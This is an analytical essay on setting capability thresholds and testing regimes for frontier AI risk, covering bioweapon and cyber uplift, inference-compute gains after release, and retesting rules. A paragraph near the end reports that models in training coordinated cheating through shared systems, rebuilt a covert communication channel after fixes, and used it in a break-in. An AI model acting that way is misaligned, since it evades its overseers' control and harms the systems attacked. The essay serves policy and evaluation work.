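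Frazier wants the US Congress to require supervised access to AI tools for designing proteins and genes, and security tests for systems that can act on their own. He also wants a national biodefence programme that can quickly identify engineered organisms and produce vaccines, and critical infrastructure to have backup controls isolated from other networks. He would leave what he calls "boring AI", such as tutoring programs and hospital schedulers, to consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. He argues that broad AI rules hurt small companies most because they can't afford compliance departments, and he thinks Congress is more likely to pass rules about national security than about online content.

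These are good reasons for narrow rules, but the word "impractical" makes the proposal much broader than it sounds, because any large improvement can make an impractical crime practical. In his bioweapons example, only the design of new pathogens could be a first-of-kind capability. A regulator who covered only strictly new capabilities would have to leave out the rest of the example, which is about existing capabilities spreading to more people.

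Frazier's main example of an old problem is deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings. He thinks existing law can largely handle them with modest changes. Fraud is illegal however someone commits it, but enforcing the law takes people. Suppose the police can investigate 1,000 frauds a year and AI raises the total from 2,000 to 20,000. The share they investigate falls from half to one in twenty, although the crime and the law are the same. Frazier could reply that the remedy is more investigators and better checks by banks, not tests of AI models. He may be right, but the problem would still need a good deal of public money and attention.

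Frazier finds privacy harder to classify. Privacy law mostly relies on consent, but AI can infer things that people never agreed to share, such as a pregnancy from a shopping history. He calls this a genuine threshold breach, but admits that reasonable people might see it as an intensification of an old problem. They would have a good case, because by 2012 the American retailer Target was reportedly using ordinary statistics to predict pregnancies from purchases.

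He concludes that his framework should be a guide and not a rigid classification. This is fair, but it weakens the proposal, because people can already tell obvious cases apart, such as a bioweapon and a hospital scheduler, without a framework. His privacy example suggests a better rule, which is to ask whether existing laws and defences still work. Consent rules fail to cover inferred information whether or not the ability to infer it is new, and fraud law can fail because there is too much fraud.

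### Ladders and gates

A scheme that CSIS published in 2026 considers how far a particular actor is from causing a particular harm, instead of classifying abilities as new or old. It uses the term "gate" for the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor, and "ladder" for everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, equipment, skills and access. An AI model can add rungs that the actor's ladder is missing. The height of a gate shows only how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be.

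Suppose that recreating a known virus takes ten steps. A well-equipped laboratory can complete all ten. A novice who has rented equipment and practised for a year can complete seven, but lacks the know-how for the other three. A new model supplies that know-how. This gives the novice a first-of-kind capability, because they can now recreate the virus, but it only improves the laboratory's speed, from six months to four.

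Most novices would start lower. A novice with four rungs would still be three short, which fits the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to how many novices finished. Making a virus that nobody has made before also requires a working design. A model that supplied the design might get the laboratory past a step that nobody had completed, but it would do little for a novice who couldn't build the virus.

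Only making the new virus would be a first-of-kind capability by the definition used so far, because the laboratory could already make the known one. But the novice's progress could easily be more dangerous if there are many such novices. Both would count as significantly dangerous under CSIS's scheme, which covers capabilities that let more people cause a harm, or that make the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

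The ladder image's main weakness is that it makes the rungs look interchangeable. Suppose a project needs both good information and skilled laboratory work, and the actor has a 60% chance of getting the information right and a 2% chance of getting the laboratory work right. The chance of getting both right is 1.2%. A model that raises the chance for information to 95% brings the overall chance to only 1.9%, while one that raises the chance for laboratory work to 10% brings it to 6%. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a threshold for biology to count gains only at the stages that still hold people back.

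They also point out that an attacker can sometimes complete a stage in several ways. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is about a 27% chance that at least one works. A tester who examined only one route would therefore underestimate the danger.

### Working back from acceptable risk

Testers can't decide which harms to address first from ladders and gates alone, because the choice also depends on how bad each harm is and how many people would attempt it. Koessler and colleagues would begin with those questions. A company, or preferably a regulator, would decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers would then model how an AI capability could lead to harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. They would set the capability threshold at that level.

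For example, suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a serious attack once a year and 1% of attempts succeed, which averages one success every two years. Suppose also that society will accept one extra success per decade. If all 50 groups can use a new model, the threshold is the level of ability that raises their success rate from 1% to 1.2%. If only ten can use it, the threshold is the level that raises the rate for those ten to 2%. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release openly but safe enough to offer to selected customers.

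This calculation gives a new weapon and an old one the same priority if they add the same expected harm.

Risk is much harder to measure than capability. Developers can run a hacking test repeatedly under controlled conditions, which isn't possible when measuring how many real attacks a model caused. There have also been few serious incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to estimate the risk as low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require different experts to estimate different steps of an attack, which would make the overall risk estimate harder to manipulate.

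People disagree even about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of safety rules in which the maximum allowed probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. This disagreement is another reason they want risk estimates only to help set capability thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply this approach. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In their model, public access to an AI as capable as Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion, nearly three-quarters of it through phishing, email fraud and common malware. If that is right, most of the added harm comes from existing types of crime that AI makes more effective. However, they chose the split between crimes themselves and assumed that AI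 gives defenders no help, so the figure is more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the harm.

They could not set any threshold for biology, because successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. The method is therefore weakest for the new and catastrophic dangers that most worry Frazier. This is a good argument for his approach in biology, because an unprecedented ability may be the best warning available when nobody can estimate the risk.

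### Models that improve after release

All three approaches depend on knowing what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests before release are becoming a worse guide to this, because users can get more out of a model without changing it. They describe three sources of such gains:

- **Computing at use:** the user lets the model work for longer or make more attempts.
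- **Better tools:** the user connects the model to other software, or has several copies work together.
- **Restricted assets:** the user gives the model something its developer didn't have, such as secret data or specialised equipment.

At least one model besides GPT-5.3 Codex has gained a lot from a larger token budget, and an attacker needs no special skill to raise that budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when testers let it process 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. No model could finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

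Suppose a company sets its threshold at a time horizon of two hours. It tests this model with 2.5 million tokens, measures a time horizon of 40 minutes and releases it. Anyone willing to pay for twenty times as many tokens already has a model above the threshold. If the price per token falls fivefold a year, then within two years the larger run will cost no more than the smaller one did at release.

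Better tools can spread even faster, because anyone can copy a published method for running a model, even if the model stays private. For example, Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it found a previously unknown software flaw. Fewer people can benefit from restricted data. A government with a secret collection of software flaws might get far more from a model than the developer's tests suggest, but most criminals have no similar collection.

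These gains have limits. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off as a model uses more tokens. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power when it runs to catch up. AISI saw no levelling off in its simulated network attacks at up to 100 million tokens, but on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A model used for hacking can check whether an attack succeeded, so hacking tests probably go out of date faster than tests of medical advice.

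Current rules for retesting cover these gains unevenly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and another for a later version if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Google tries to allow for later gains by testing with extra tools and computing, and it sets alert levels below its critical ones. But the framework doesn't clearly require a new assessment if users find a better way to run an unchanged model.

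The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers this case better. Companies that follow it must update a model's risk report if new tools or more computing power at run time materially change what the model can do. They must also do so every six months for their most capable models, unless the model's abilities haven't changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to an established model. An older model can drop out of the six-month rule just as it becomes cheap enough for many more people to use.

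Retesting helps only if someone can act on the result. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so before releasing the weights it should test the model with the tools and computing power that attackers are likely to have a year or two later. A retest after release can still warn defenders.

### Two ways to spend a testing budget

Suppose a testing team has 100 weeks of staff time a year. Under a firsts-only plan, it spends five weeks looking for each of twenty dangerous abilities that no model has yet shown, and stops following an ability once a model shows it. Under a tracking plan, it looks for only twelve of them and spends the other 40 weeks following four abilities that models already have. For each of those four, it checks every three months how often attempts succeed, how much a success costs, and whether an open model or an older model with new tools now has the ability.

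| What happens | Firsts-only plan | Tracking plan |
|---|---|---|
| A model gains one of the eight abilities that only the first plan covers | Can catch it | Misses it |
| A known attack goes from working 10% of the time to 60% | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The cost of a successful attack falls from $5,000 to $50 | Misses it | Can catch it |
| An open model gains an ability that closed models already had | Misses it | Can catch it |
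| A model gains an ability that nobody thought to list | Misses it | Misses it |

The choice depends on how much damage each warning would prevent. Suppose each of the eight extra abilities has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year, and each of the four known ones has a 25% chance of a dangerous improvement. If a timely warning of an improvement prevents $200 million of damage, tracking the known abilities prevents an average of $200 million of damage a year. Searching for the extra abilities would produce an average of only 0.08 warnings a year, so each warning would have to prevent $2.5 billion of damage to match that. A warning about one more hacking technique will rarely prevent that much, but a warning about a new kind of pathogen might if it gave governments time to prepare a vaccine.

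The firsts-only plan is therefore better where a single use could be catastrophic, defences take years to build and few people have the ability yet. Tracking is better where attackers repeat the same harm many times, the ability spreads quickly and a later warning still helps defenders. For example, a hospital that learns an attack has become cheap and reliable can install security updates sooner.

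The two plans also need different kinds of test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests run with a lot of compute show what well-funded attackers could do, while tests run with little show what many people could do. A search for new abilities therefore needs long, expensive runs. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, so the cost of further gains rises quickly.

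Tracking improvements takes many more attempts than searching for new abilities, though each attempt can cost less. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which left its true success rate very uncertain. Twenty successes in a hundred would have narrowed the range to between 13% and 29%. Even a search for new abilities can miss one if it makes too few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and appearing to lack the ability.

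Neither plan tests whether models stay within their instructions, so testing under either one might not have predicted the Hugging Face break-in. The incident also suggests that finding and fixing a problem once is not enough. According to a timeline CSIS cites, models that OpenAI was training had used shared systems to coordinate cheating weeks before the break-in. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

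Organisations could also divide the work. A company can test its new model before anyone else has it, so it is best placed to look for new abilities. A public institute can track one ability across many companies' models, including open ones, and some of that work takes few resources because prices and open releases are public.
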